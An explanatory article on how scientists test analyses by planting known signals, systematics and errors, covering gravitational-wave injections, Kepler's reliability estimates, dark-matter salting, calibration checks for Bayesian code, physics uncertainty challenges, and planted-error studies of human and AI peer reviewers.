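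The estimate was correct, because the signal was in the data and noise had not produced it. A false-alarm rate per year of noise does not account for the possibility that a person planted the signal. Fong and colleagues also point out that a plot of the data showed only an ugly spike left by the false start or stop of the injection. A physicist who rejected the candidate after seeing the plot would have rejected a genuine merger waveform.

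### Kepler's planted and impossible planets

LIGO's injections measure what a search misses. Physicists need a separate method, such as the time shifts, to measure how often the search mistakes noise for a signal. The final planet catalogue from NASA's Kepler space telescope, DR25, included both kinds of measurement.

Kepler watched nearly 200,000 stars for four years. When a planet passes in front of its star, the star dims slightly, and the dip repeats once per orbit. A pipeline looked for repeating dips, and a program called the Robovetter decided which of them were planet candidates. Because this step involved no human judgement, the team could put any number of simulated cases through the same process as the real ones. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2018) describes how they did this.

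The team measured completeness, Kepler's term for the detection rate, by planting artificial transits in the images of real stars. To measure reliability, the share of candidates that are not noise, they needed data with realistic noise but no planets, so that any candidate had to be a false alarm. They made some of these data by turning the light curves upside down, so that real dips became bumps and only noise could still look like a transit. They made the rest by scrambling the order of long stretches of observation, which broke the regular spacing of real transits but kept much of the noise intact.

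Suppose the Robovetter correctly rejects a share E of the false alarms in the inverted and scrambled data. In the real data, it rejects F detections and accepts C as candidates. If the noise is similar and nearly all the rejected detections are false, then about F(1 − E)/E false alarms have slipped through, so

reliability = 1 − F(1 − E)/(E × C).

If E is 98.5 percent, F is 1,000 and C is 300, about 15 of the candidates are noise and the reliability is 95 percent. If there are only 30 candidates, the same 15 false alarms are half of them. A good checker gives poor results when true cases are rare, as with the reviewer of the balance reports.

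Kepler had this problem with planets in Earth-like orbits. For periods under 100 days, completeness was above 85 percent and reliability above 98 percent. For weak signals with periods between 200 and 500 days, completeness was 73.5 percent and reliability only 37.2 percent, so nearly two thirds of those candidates were probably noise. For such signals around Sun-like stars, completeness was 76.7 percent and reliability 50.5 percent. These completeness figures cover only the Robovetter's decisions about dips the pipeline had already found. The team separately measured how many the pipeline missed.

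The results changed what astronomers could claim about individual planets. In *Kepler's Earth-like Planets Should Not Be Confirmed Without Independent Detection*, Mullally, Thompson and colleagues (2018) argued that Kepler-452b, a planet with a 385-day orbit that was famous for its resemblance to Earth, should count as a candidate again. They argued that astronomers could not rule out an instrumental artefact with 99 percent confidence.

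Neither way of making planet-free data reproduces all the noise. For example, some of Kepler's pixels suddenly lost sensitivity and slowly recovered, which can imitate a dip, but inverting the data turns that dip into a jump in brightness. The reliability figure covers only noise, so astronomers need other tests to recognise real dips that have no planet behind them, such as those produced by a pair of stars that eclipse each other.

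### Salt in the dark-matter data

Physicists looking for dark matter expect very few events, so one or two decisions about which events to keep can change the result. Salting the data with fake events, as the CDMSlite experiment did in the case described earlier, makes it risky to tailor those decisions to a desired result. If an analyst invents a rule to remove an inconvenient event, that event may be a fake, and the experimenters will notice its loss when they count how many fakes survived.

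The LUX experiment searched for dark matter with a tank of liquid xenon in a former gold mine in South Dakota. For its final search, the team added fake signals, called salt, to the data. A dark-matter particle that struck a xenon nucleus would cause a flash of light, then a second flash from the electrons it knocked loose. *Results from a Search for Dark Matter in the Complete LUX Exposure* (LUX Collaboration, 2017) describes how the team imitated such collisions by pairing the two kinds of flash from calibration data. The analysts did not know how many fakes there were or what range of energies they covered. Someone outside the collaboration kept the list of fakes until the team had settled its selection rules and statistical model.

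After removing the salt, the physicists found two kinds of abnormal event in the real data. In one, a single light sensor had picked up most of the first flash, which suggested light leaking in from outside the main volume. In the other, the flash looked as if it came from xenon gas above the liquid. The team added two loose cuts to remove these events. The cuts had good physical justification, but the analysts chose them after learning which events were real, so the salt could no longer protect this step from bias.

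LUX's larger successor, LZ, also used salt in the search reported in *Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure of the LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ) Experiment* (2024). In both experiments, salt can show whether the selection rules discard the kind of event the physicists expect. It can't show whether they have thought of every background, because a fake collision contains only what they already know how to imitate. Salt added to recorded data also doesn't test how the xenon would respond to a collision.

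### Mutations on a known list

Cancer researchers look for somatic mutations, which arise in a tumour and are absent from the patient's healthy cells. To find them, software compares short pieces of DNA sequenced from the tumour with pieces from healthy tissue. Nobody has a complete list of the mutations in a real tumour, so it is hard to tell which program is best.

Ewing, Houlahan and colleagues (2015), in *Combining tumor genome simulation with crowdsourcing to benchmark somatic single-nucleotide-variant detection*, made artificial tumours with a tool called BAMSurgeon. The tool divides real sequencing reads from one sample into two sets, one representing healthy tissue and the other the tumour. It changes single DNA letters at chosen places in some of the tumour reads, then matches the altered reads to the reference genome again. Changing only a fraction of the reads imitates a mutation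 that only some of the tumour's cells carry.

Because of the split, this test can measure false alarms as well as missed mutations, as Kepler's did. Both sets of reads come from the same sample, so any mutation a program reports beyond the planted ones is almost certainly a false alarm. If the mutations were spiked into a real tumour, an unplanted mutation might be a natural one.

The DREAM Somatic Mutation Calling Challenge invited research groups to try their software on three such tumours, and Ewing and colleagues compared 248 sets of results. Different programs had different characteristic errors. Combining several programs gave better results than the best single program on all three tumours, as one might expect if their errors only partly overlap.

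The false alarms also had a pattern, which an overall error rate would not have revealed. Biologists classify a mutation by the DNA letters on either side of it, because mutations with different causes tend to occur beside different letters. Although no disease was involved, the false mutations had a profile very similar to one that researchers had found in human tumours. In a real tumour, someone could have mistaken this profile for a trace of the disease's history.

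BAMSurgeon keeps the sequencing machine's real errors, which makes its tumours more realistic than fully simulated ones. But because it works on reads that already exist, it doesn't test whether the laboratory took a representative piece of the tumour or damaged the DNA while preparing it. It also depends on placing the original reads in the genome, which is difficult in repetitive regions, so those regions are harder to test fairly.

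### Proteins that cannot be there

Researchers in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, use a test that plants possible wrong answers instead of signals. A mass spectrometer breaks peptides, short pieces of protein, into fragments and measures their masses. Software then searches a database for the sequence that best explains each measurement. It reports a list of peptides with a claimed false-discovery rate, usually 1 percent, which is the share of the list expected to be wrong.

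The software generally estimates this rate by adding its own nonsense sequences, called decoys, and counting how often they match. A tester can't check the estimate with the same decoys, because the software treats them differently from real sequences. In an entrapment test, the tester secretly adds other sequences to the database that should not be in the sample, for example from another species. The software treats them as ordinary candidates, and any that appear in its list are mistakes.

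Counting these mistakes is not enough, because the software can also wrongly report a sequence from the original database. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis using entrapment*, published in *Nature Methods*, explain how to allow for this. Let E now be the number of entrapment sequences in the list, T the number of other sequences, and r the size of the entrapment database relative to the original. The estimated share of errors is

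E(1 + 1/r)/(T + E).

Suppose the two databases are equally large, so r = 1, and the software reports 10,000 peptides, including 80 from the entrapment database. At least 0.8 percent of the list is wrong. But a false match was equally likely to come from either database, so there are probably about 80 more errors among the other peptides, and the estimate is 1.6 percent. A tester who used only the first figure would conclude that the software had kept the error rate within its stated limit of 1 percent. Wen and colleagues found that published studies had made this mistake, treating a lower limit as proof that the error rate was under control. Other studies had used an invalid formula.

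They then tested popular programs, using a more sensitive version of the method that pairs each real sequence with a shuffled copy. The results depended on how the mass spectrometer had collected the data. In the older approach, the instrument selects peptides one at a time, and programs for such data generally kept to their claimed error rates. In data-independent acquisition, the instrument fragments many peptides together, and the software has to work out which fragments came from which peptide. None of the three programs tested on these data, DIA-NN, Spectronaut and EncyclopeDIA, consistently kept to its claimed peptide error rate across the datasets. The problem was worse when the programs combined peptides into a list of proteins.

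Entrapment thus tests the error rate a program reports, which a detection rate alone cannot do. (Testing the stated uncertainty of a measurement requires comparing it with the actual error.) The calculation assumes that a false match is as likely to land on any given entrapment sequence as on any given original one. This may not hold if the software often confuses a peptide with a close relative from the same organism, because such mistakes are less likely to involve a foreign or shuffled sequence. The true error rate would then be higher than the estimate.

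## How do planted systematics test a stated uncertainty?

A pipeline can recover a planted signal, as LIGO's did, and still misstate the uncertainty of its measurement. If the laboratory with the balance reports 100.3 ± 0.1 grams for a 100-gram block, but its results vary by 0.35 grams, the value is reasonable but the stated uncertainty is too small. A tester needs many datasets with known true values to judge the uncertainty, because a single result may be close to the truth by luck.

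### Pulls and coverage

The pull of a result is its distance from the true value, divided by the uncertainty the analysis reported:

pull = (reported value − true value) / reported uncertainty.

A result of 100.7 ± 0.35 grams for the 100-gram block is off by twice its stated uncertainty, so its pull is 2. If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors follow a bell curve, the pulls from many datasets average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. Coverage is the share of reported intervals that contain the true value. An interval of one standard error on either side of the result should contain it about 68 percent of the time.

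Suppose the laboratory simulates 100 datasets for the block, and each gives a result with a standard error of 0.35 grams. The tester then raises the calibration constant by 0.175 percent. This adds 0.175 grams, or half a standard error, to every result.

| Expected in 100 datasets | Correct constant | Planted shift |
|---|---|---|
| Average pull | 0 ± 0.1 | 0.5 ± 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of the pulls | 1 | 1 |
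| 68% intervals that contain the truth | 68 ± 5 | 62 ± 5 |
| 95% intervals that contain the truth | 95 ± 2 | 92 ± 3 |

The ± figures show how much each number varies by chance between sets of 100 datasets. The average pull is five standard errors from zero, so the tester would almost certainly notice the shift. Coverage drops by only six intervals, which could easily be chance. The tester would need about 1,600 datasets to see the shift in coverage as clearly as in the average pull with 100.

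The pulls also help identify the error. If the laboratory had the right constant but reported half the true uncertainty, the average pull would be zero, the standard deviation would be 2 and coverage would fall to 38 percent. If the constant were too high in half the datasets and too low by the same amount in the other half, the average pull would also be zero, but the standard deviation would be 1.12 and coverage would be 62 percent, the same as for the constant shift.

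A fixed shift lowers coverage more as the number of readings grows. With four times as many readings, the standard error halves, so the same 0.175-gram shift equals one standard error and coverage falls to 48 percent. With 100 times as many readings, almost no interval contains the true value.

The laboratory can allow for an uncertain constant by adding a systematic uncertainty of 0.175 grams to the statistical one. The two combine to 0.39 grams (the square root of the sum of their squares), and coverage returns to 68 percent. But the average pull is still 0.45 because the results are still too heavy on average, so correct coverage doesn't prove that the results are unbiased.

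### Contaminated mock data

Cosmologists have only one universe to measure and don't know its true properties, so they plant systematics in mock data. They choose the true values, calculate what their instruments would record, add a known contamination and run the usual analysis. They then divide the shift in the result by the result's stated uncertainty. This ratio is similar to the average pull in the example.

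Xu, Eifler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constraining baryonic feedback and cosmology from DES Y3 and Planck PR4* before analysing real data from the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies, and from Planck, a satellite that observed the oldest light in the universe. Gravity bends the light from distant galaxies, which slightly distorts their apparent shapes. Cosmologists use these distortions to measure how much matter there is and how strongly it clumps, which they combine into a quantity called S8.

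The team planted three systematics:

- **Baryonic feedback.** Stars and black holes push gas out of galaxies, which smooths out matter on small scales. The team built a correction for this from 397 computer simulations. They contaminated the mock data with six scenarios: one without feedback, two from other simulation projects, and three from simulations they had held back when building the correction.
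- **Telescope blur.** Software removes the blur from galaxy images, but never perfectly. The team estimated the remaining error and planted a pessimistic version, two standard deviations above the best estimate.
- **A mismatched formula.** The team created mock data with one model of how gravity makes matter clump on small scales, and analysed the data with another.

Before running the tests, they decided to tolerate a bias of up to 0.3 standard deviations from one systematic, 0.42 from two and 0.52 from three. The limits grow with the square root of the number of systematics because independent errors add up that way. The limits applied to the amount and clumping of matter jointly, and to the strength of the feedback separately. For a single quantity, a bias of 0.3 standard deviations lowers the coverage of a 68 percent interval to 66 percent, and a bias of 0.52 lowers it to 62 percent,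 as in the balance example.

The tests took hundreds of mock analyses, which were practical only because a neural network made each one about 1,000 times faster. Every case passed, but the biases grew considerably when all three systematics were present. The biases almost reached the limit with the strongest or weakest of the held-back feedback scenarios. The systematics interacted, which tests of one at a time would have missed. The correction for feedback can absorb an error in the gravity formula and so give the wrong feedback strength.

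The team also added outside measurements of the amount of gas and stars in galaxy groups to constrain the feedback. This reduced the bias in the strong and weak scenarios but increased it in the average one, because that simulation deviates from the usual relation between feedback and gas. With these measurements, the real data gave an S8 of 0.8073 ± 0.0094, so a bias of 0.3 standard deviations in S8 alone would be about 0.003.

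### Ranking the truth

Many of these analyses are Bayesian. They start with a prior, which describes how plausible each value is before the data come in, and use the data to update it to a posterior, which describes the same thing afterwards. Software usually returns the posterior as a large sample of possible values, and their spread is the stated uncertainty. A bug in the sampling code can make this spread wrong without a visible sign.

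*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced a general test for such code, which refined a method that Cook, Gelman and Rubin had published in 2006. For the balance, it would work like this:

1. Draw a true weight from the prior, say 103.2 grams.
2. Simulate five readings for a block of that weight.
3. Run the analysis on the readings and take 99 values from the posterior.
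4. Count how many of the 99 are below 103.2. This is the rank of the truth, from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat this a thousand times, with a new true weight each time, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the code is correct, the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. This is because the true weight and the 99 sampled values all follow the same distribution given the readings, so the true weight is equally likely to have any rank. If the posterior is too narrow, the true weight falls above or below most of the sampled values too often, and the histogram rises at both ends. A posterior that is too wide produces a hump in the middle. With the planted shift of half a standard error and a broad prior, the true weight would fall in the lowest tenth of the ranks 22 percent of the time and in the highest tenth only 4 percent of the time.

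Recovering one planted truth is a much weaker test. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that a 95 percent interval should miss the truth one time in twenty, and that a correct Bayesian analysis is calibrated only on average over the prior, not for every parameter value. Simulation-based calibration can therefore pass code that works for most datasets but fails on the scientist's own. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that addresses this by checking the analysis conditional on the observed data.

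### Geweke's test

An older test amplifies the effects of small bugs. The econometrician John Geweke described it in *Getting it right* (2004) and used it to find and correct errors in two published articles.

The tester generates pairs, each a true value and a dataset, in two ways. The first is to draw a value from the prior and simulate data from it, as before. The second is to start with such a pair, then alternate between drawing a new value given the current data, using the sampling code, and simulating new data from that value. If the code is correct, both methods produce pairs with the same distribution, so any average the tester calculates should agree between the two methods, apart from chance differences.

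Grosse (2013), in *Testing MCMC code, part 2*, gives the example of a bug that makes the estimated noise variance 1 percent too large. Nobody would notice this in an analysis of real data. Geweke's test generates the next dataset from that estimate, so the dataset has 1 percent more noise, and the bug adds another 1 percent. If nothing limited this growth, the variance would be 2.7 times its correct value after 100 rounds. The test doesn't show where the bug is, so Grosse advises running it only after the parts of the code have passed their own tests.

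*Convergence diagnostics*, a textbook chapter, tests Geweke's method on a deliberate mistake in a model of how the rate of mining disasters changed over time. The model has three unknowns. When the two procedures that the method compares used the same prior, the test found no difference. The planted mistake was to give them different priors, and the test then flagged two of the three unknowns. A tester who had checked only the third would have missed the mistake. One planted mistake is too few to estimate a detection rate.

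### Wrong posteriors that pass

Suppose a bug makes the balance software ignore the readings and return values drawn from the prior. The true weight is also drawn from the prior, so the histogram of ranks is flat. Coverage is correct too, because the middle 68 percent of the prior contains the true weight 68 percent of the time. The software also passes Geweke's test if the tester compares only the weights.

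Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show that a tester can catch this bug by ranking a quantity that also depends on the data. They recommend the likelihood, which is how probable the simulated data would be if a given value were true. Readings near 103.2 grams are much more probable for a block of 103.2 grams than for most weights drawn from the prior, so the true weight has a higher likelihood than most of the sample and the histogram is no longer flat.

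They tried this on a model with two unknowns and several deliberately wrong posteriors.

| Planted fault | Ranking each unknown | Ranking the likelihood of all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores all 3 data points | Passes | Fails after a handful of simulations |
| Ignores 1 of 3 data points | Passes | Fails after about 20 simulations |
| Ignores 1 of 20 data points | Passes | Shows only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations |
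| Treats the two unknowns as unrelated | Passes | Fails fairly quickly |

When the code ignored one of 20 points, the likelihood of that point alone exposed the fault much sooner. But a tester would already have to suspect that point.

The likelihood isn't always the best quantity to rank. In an example adapted from a discussion among users of Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, one formula had an exponent that was too small by one. The results were only somewhat biased, so an informal check would probably have missed the mistake. Ranking one of the unknowns revealed it quickly, while ranking the likelihood took longer. Modrák and colleagues prove that for any wrong posterior, some quantity will reveal the error, but calculating the one in their proof requires already knowing the correct posterior. Checking many quantities also increases the risk of a false alarm.

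### The FAIR Universe challenges

Correct coverage is easy to achieve with very wide intervals, so a good test also has to reward precision. The FAIR Universe challenges do this in public competitions. (HEP-Ex-Bench's sealed worlds test AI agents in a similar way.)

*FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) describes a challenge in particle physics. Contestants wrote programs to measure the ratio of the number of Higgs bosons in simulated collisions to the number that standard theory predicts. Each program had to report an interval that would contain the true ratio 68.27 percent of the time. The organisers planted six systematics. Three distorted the measured energies of particles, and three changed the amount of background, meaning other collisions that look similar. Contestants had a script that could produce these shifts, but didn't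 know their values in the test data. The final evaluation had 1,000 trials, each with 100 simulated experiments and a random true ratio between 0.1 and 3.

The score was

−ln((w + 0.01) × f),

where w is the average width of the intervals and f is a penalty for wrong coverage. Higher scores are better. With 100 experiments, f is 1 (no penalty) as long as coverage is between 59 and 78 percent. A shift of half a standard error, which lowers coverage to 62 percent, would usually go unpunished. Outside that range, the penalty rises steeply. Coverage of 50 percent has about the same effect on the score as making the intervals 15 times wider. Coverage of 87 percent, which is equally far off in the other direction, is like making them 8 times wider. The organisers punished overconfidence more because particle physicists consider it worse than excessive caution.

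*Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) reports a tie for first place between a team from Vienna and Ibrahim Elsharkawy of the University of Illinois. They scored 0.878 and 0.823 on the public leaderboard, which used only 10 trials. Their final evaluation scores, −0.582 and −0.576, were too close to rank. *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties* (2025) gives the top two entries' average coverage as 66.8 and 67.0 percent, with average interval widths of 0.46 and 0.50. The method it proposes has similar coverage but a wider average interval of 0.63. Intervals as narrow as the winners' would score about 0.7 without a penalty, so the negative scores suggest that coverage was off in many individual trials, though nearly right on average.

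The finalists also knew that the test never used a true ratio above 3, so they cut their intervals off there. This made the intervals narrower without making them less likely to contain the true ratio. Benato and colleagues note that such a cutoff would be meaningless in a real measurement.

A second challenge uses pulls directly. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge*, asked contestants to measure the amount and clumping of matter from simulated maps of the sky. The training maps cover 101 sets of true values, with 256 maps for each, and every map has its own planted feedback and error in the distances to galaxies. For each quantity, a contestant loses

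pull² + ln(σ²)

points, where σ is the reported uncertainty, plus a further penalty for inaccurate estimates. Without the logarithm, a contestant could shrink every pull by reporting an enormous uncertainty. With it, the average loss is smallest when σ matches the typical size of the actual errors. Reporting half the right uncertainty costs 1.6 extra points, and reporting double costs 0.6. The organisers' own entries scored 4.6 with a standard statistical method, and 8.5 and 8.7 with neural networks.

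### Systematics nobody planted

All these tests cover only the systematics that someone thought to plant. Benato and colleagues say the main limitation of the Higgs challenge is that contestants knew the exact form of every bias and had to work out only its size. The contestants could treat the six shifts as extra unknowns and estimate them along with the signal, which nobody can do for a bias they haven't thought of.

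Simulation-based calibration has the same problem because the simulated data follow the tester's own assumptions. If the balance's simulator and its analysis share a wrong constant, the histogram is still flat. Modrák and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing the model's predictions with real data.

Sometimes scientists know about a systematic but leave it out of the planted tests. Neighbouring galaxies tend to line up with each other, which can look like the effect of gravity on their light. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't describe this alignment well on small scales, but they didn't include it among the three systematics in their mock tests. They examined it separately with a second model.

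The second phase of the weak-lensing challenge, which accepted entries until October 2026, tested whether a program could detect an unfamiliar systematic. Some of the test maps came from different physics, and contestants had neither examples nor a description of it. The organisers still had to choose which alternatives to plant, but contestants couldn't build a correction for them in advance. The score is the program's detection rate, averaged over settings at which it wrongly flags between 0.1 and 5 percent of the ordinary maps. Random guessing scores about 1 percent. The organisers' standard statistical method scored 21 percent, and the neural network that had given the best measurements in the first phase scored 11 percent.

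## How many planted errors do human and AI reviewers find in papers?

Journal reviewers are often the last people who can catch an error that gets through the analysis and into the paper. Medical journals were testing their reviewers with planted errors in the 1990s, and researchers now give language models the same kind of test.

### Three tests of human reviewers

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper about a migraine drug trial and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 returned a review. On average, the reviewers found about a third of the major errors and less than a quarter of the minor ones. Two thirds missed that the results did not support the conclusions.

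In the same year, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had accepted. The 221 reviewers who replied mentioned two of them on average. Hiding the authors' names from the reviewers, or asking them to sign their reports, made no significant difference to the number they found.

Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran the largest of the three tests, with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, they anonymised three published trials and added nine major errors to each. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers and peer review, adds that each paper had five minor errors as well and that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed it. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper, or roughly 30 percent.

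The *BMJ* experiment also tested training. Some reviewers attended a workshop, some worked through a self-teaching package and the rest received no training. On the next paper, the trained reviewers found about three major errors and the untrained ones about two, but six months later the difference had disappeared. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled this trial with three others and found that training had no effect on the quality of reviews. The results varied a lot between trials, and all four had lost many participants, so training may still have a modest benefit.

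These rates probably understate what the reviewers noticed. A referee report is advice to an editor, so a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven more. Journals also usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If each reviewer found 30 percent of the errors independently, two would find 51 percent between them and three would find 66 percent. In practice they would find fewer, because reviewers tend to notice the same easy errors.

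### Language models on the *BMJ* papers

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the *BMJ* test to 15 language models. Gomenyuk (2026) reports in the Russian news article *Large Language Models Found Methodological Errors in Clinical Trials Better Than People* that the models found 53 to 99 percent of the errors, compared with about 27 percent for the human reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 found 99 percent, GPT-6.1 Sol 94 percent and GPT-6 Luna 86 percent. The models took 1.4 to 16.3 minutes per review on average, while the untrained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial took nearly two hours.

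The old papers and their errors have been public for years, so a model might have memorized them. To reduce this risk, the team added a second set of trials, published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Models still have an advantage on the new set because problems such as biased allocation to treatment groups or missing ethical approval are standard items on checklists for medical trials. A model can work through the whole checklist, while a human reviewer may get tired or stop after finding enough to reject the paper. Success in finding these errors may not carry over to finding a wrong equation in an astrophysics paper.

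Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 scored the reviews, and both came from the same company as the top-scoring model. Favouritism was less likely because they did not know which model had written each review and used a fixed answer key. A detection rate of 99 percent does not measure how many false alarms a reviewer raised.

### 357 errors in 30 preprints

For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 astrophysics and machine-learning preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. All 30 appeared after the models' training data ended. The errors were of four types and had three levels of severity: subtle, clear and blatant.

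A subtle numerical error changed the upper end of a range in an abstract from 0.34 to 0.35 but left 0.34 in the body. A clear one changed −1.5 to −5.1. A blatant one described about 40 percent of a set of models as physically inadmissible and the remaining 75 percent as acceptable, a total of 115 percent. Citation errors ranged from a slightly misquoted value to a reversed conclusion. Mathematical errors included flipped signs and deleted terms, and "general" errors ranged from typos to an abstract that contradicted the rest of the paper.

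A language model wrote each error. A program checked that the edit changed a passage that occurred exactly once, left the citation labels alone and still produced a working document, but not that the new text was wrong. In one subtle citation error, the model deleted "Schechter-like" from the description of a formula taken from another paper. The shorter sentence is vaguer but still true, so a reviewer who ignored it arguably made no mistake. Abram's warning that somebody has to verify AI-written errors applies here, because some of the subtle errors that reviewers missed may not have been errors.

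Three language models from different companies voted on whether each review had identified each planted error. One of the researchers then scored the reviews of a single paper without seeing the votes, and reached the same decision as the models in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the models credited a review with finding an error that the researcher thought it had missed, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

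The team tested twelve reviewers. Six were single language models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with a short and a long prompt. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one had nearly 6,000 words of instructions. Two more used the same prompts with Claude Code, a coding agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could execute programs and download papers. The team's own reviewer, Skepthical, uses models from all three companies and has separate modules for citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues. The other three were existing AI reviewers from other groups.

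This table gives the percentage of planted errors that the main systems found, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 61 / 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
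| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 29 / 34 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |

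The 95 percent intervals are about 5 to 9 points either way for the overall rates and often 10 to 20 points for a single type of error, so small differences could be due to chance. The gap between models on the short prompt is far larger. GPT-5.5 found about 49 percentage points more of the errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro in astrophysics and 53 points more in machine learning, mostly because it found more of the errors in mathematics and numbers. Although all three were leading models from large companies, their results differed too much for an average for "AI reviewers" to describe any of them well.

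### Severity and difficulty

Blatant errors were generally easier to find than subtle ones, but how much easier varied. The next table pools results from the reviewers that found more than a few errors.

| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9 / 22% | 13 / 31% | 24 / 52% |
| Numbers | 54 / 57% | 59 / 70% | 72 / 71% |
| Mathematics | 47 / 55% | 40 / 59% | 59 / 64% |
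| General | 54 / 71% | 41 / 45% | 69 / 81% |

Only the trend for citations was statistically significant in both fields. Among general issues, reviewers found more of the subtle errors than of the clear ones, because the subtle ones were things like a repeated word or "affect" in place of "effect". The clear ones were more harmful, and included a method that didn't match the results and a reference to preliminary checks that appeared nowhere else in the paper.

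### What the prompt changed

Using the same model and tools, Claude Code detected more errors with the long prompt than with the short one. The long prompt raised its detection rate by 32 percentage points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning. It also led Claude Code to write and run 21 Python scripts to check the astrophysics papers, whereas with the short prompt it read each paper and replied without writing any.

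To find out which part of the instructions mattered, the team wrote a third prompt of 471 words that named the four types of error and gave a brief example of each, but left out the detailed advice on how to look for them. With this prompt, Claude Code kept at least three quarters of the gain in both fields, so most of the improvement came from telling the agent what kinds of error to look for. Those were the kinds the testers had planted. Any careful reviewer might check for such broad categories, but the rates for the longer prompts still reflect some advance knowledge of the test. The short prompt is closer to what the *BMJ* reviewers received.

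In astrophysics, the 471-word prompt raised the share of Claude Code's objections that were false from 7 to 17 percent. With the full instructions, the share was only 3.5 percent. The detailed advice improved detection less than the list of error types did, but it led the agent to raise fewer false objections.

### Citations need the cited paper

Most reviewers did worst on citation errors. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47 percent of them, and no other system found more than 27 percent. Skepthical has to download the cited papers from an archive and compare them with the claims. Claude Code had access to the same archive but never downloaded a paper, even with the long prompt.

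This advantage disappeared in machine learning. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 found 58 percent of the citation errors with the long prompt and no downloads, slightly more than Skepthical. One reason is that 14 of the 45 planted citation errors in machine learning could be detected from general knowledge of the field, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, compared with only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seemed to have learned the machine-learning literature better, since they caught more of the errors that should have required reading the cited paper.

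Forced retrieval works only on the claims that a system selects for checking. Skepthical selects at most 13 per paper, and most of the errors its citation module missed were in sentences it had never selected. The module identified 11 of the 21 citation errors that Skepthical found in astrophysics, and other parts of the system caught the rest. The mathematics module identified a smaller share, 7 of 31.

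Skepthical's overall lead is also smaller than it appears in the main comparison. A single call to GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt found 69 percent of the astrophysics errors and 76 percent of the machine learning errors, compared with 71 and 77 percent for Skepthical. These differences are not statistically significant, though the single call raised more false alarms.

### False alarms as a share of objections

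The study's false-alarm rate is the share of objections to clean papers that were clearly false. Skepthical made 106 objections to the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and 3 were clearly false, a rate of 2.8 percent. In machine learning, 4 of its 99 objections were clearly false. That is about one false objection for every four papers, which an author could easily deal with.

The percentage of a reviewer's objections that are false can rise even when the reviewer makes fewer false objections, if its total number of objections falls faster. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 made 131 objections to the machine-learning papers, of which 12 (9 percent) were false. With the long prompt, it made 69, of which 9 (13 percent) were false. The long prompt mainly removed minor general remarks, which are rarely wrong.

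Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10 percent. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable than the rest. Across the leading models, 30 percent of mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning, compared with 3 percent of general objections. Mathematical objections made up half of all false alarms.

The study's evidence on false objections is weaker than its evidence on detection, because there is no record of which objections to a clean paper are valid. Three language models judged the general objections and often disagreed. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 when they only had to look for a planted error in a review. Ambiguous objections did not count as false. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical objections, so any systematic error in that module could make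 Skepthical look more accurate than it is, or its competitors less accurate than they are. The researchers did not check any of these verdicts by hand.

### From 30 to 99 percent in economics

Between January and April 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's project used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of public policies. Checking them all by hand would have cost too much, so in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) they tested AI reviewers. They listed the errors that such papers can contain, in a classification called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), and tested how many of these errors 80 different checkers could find.

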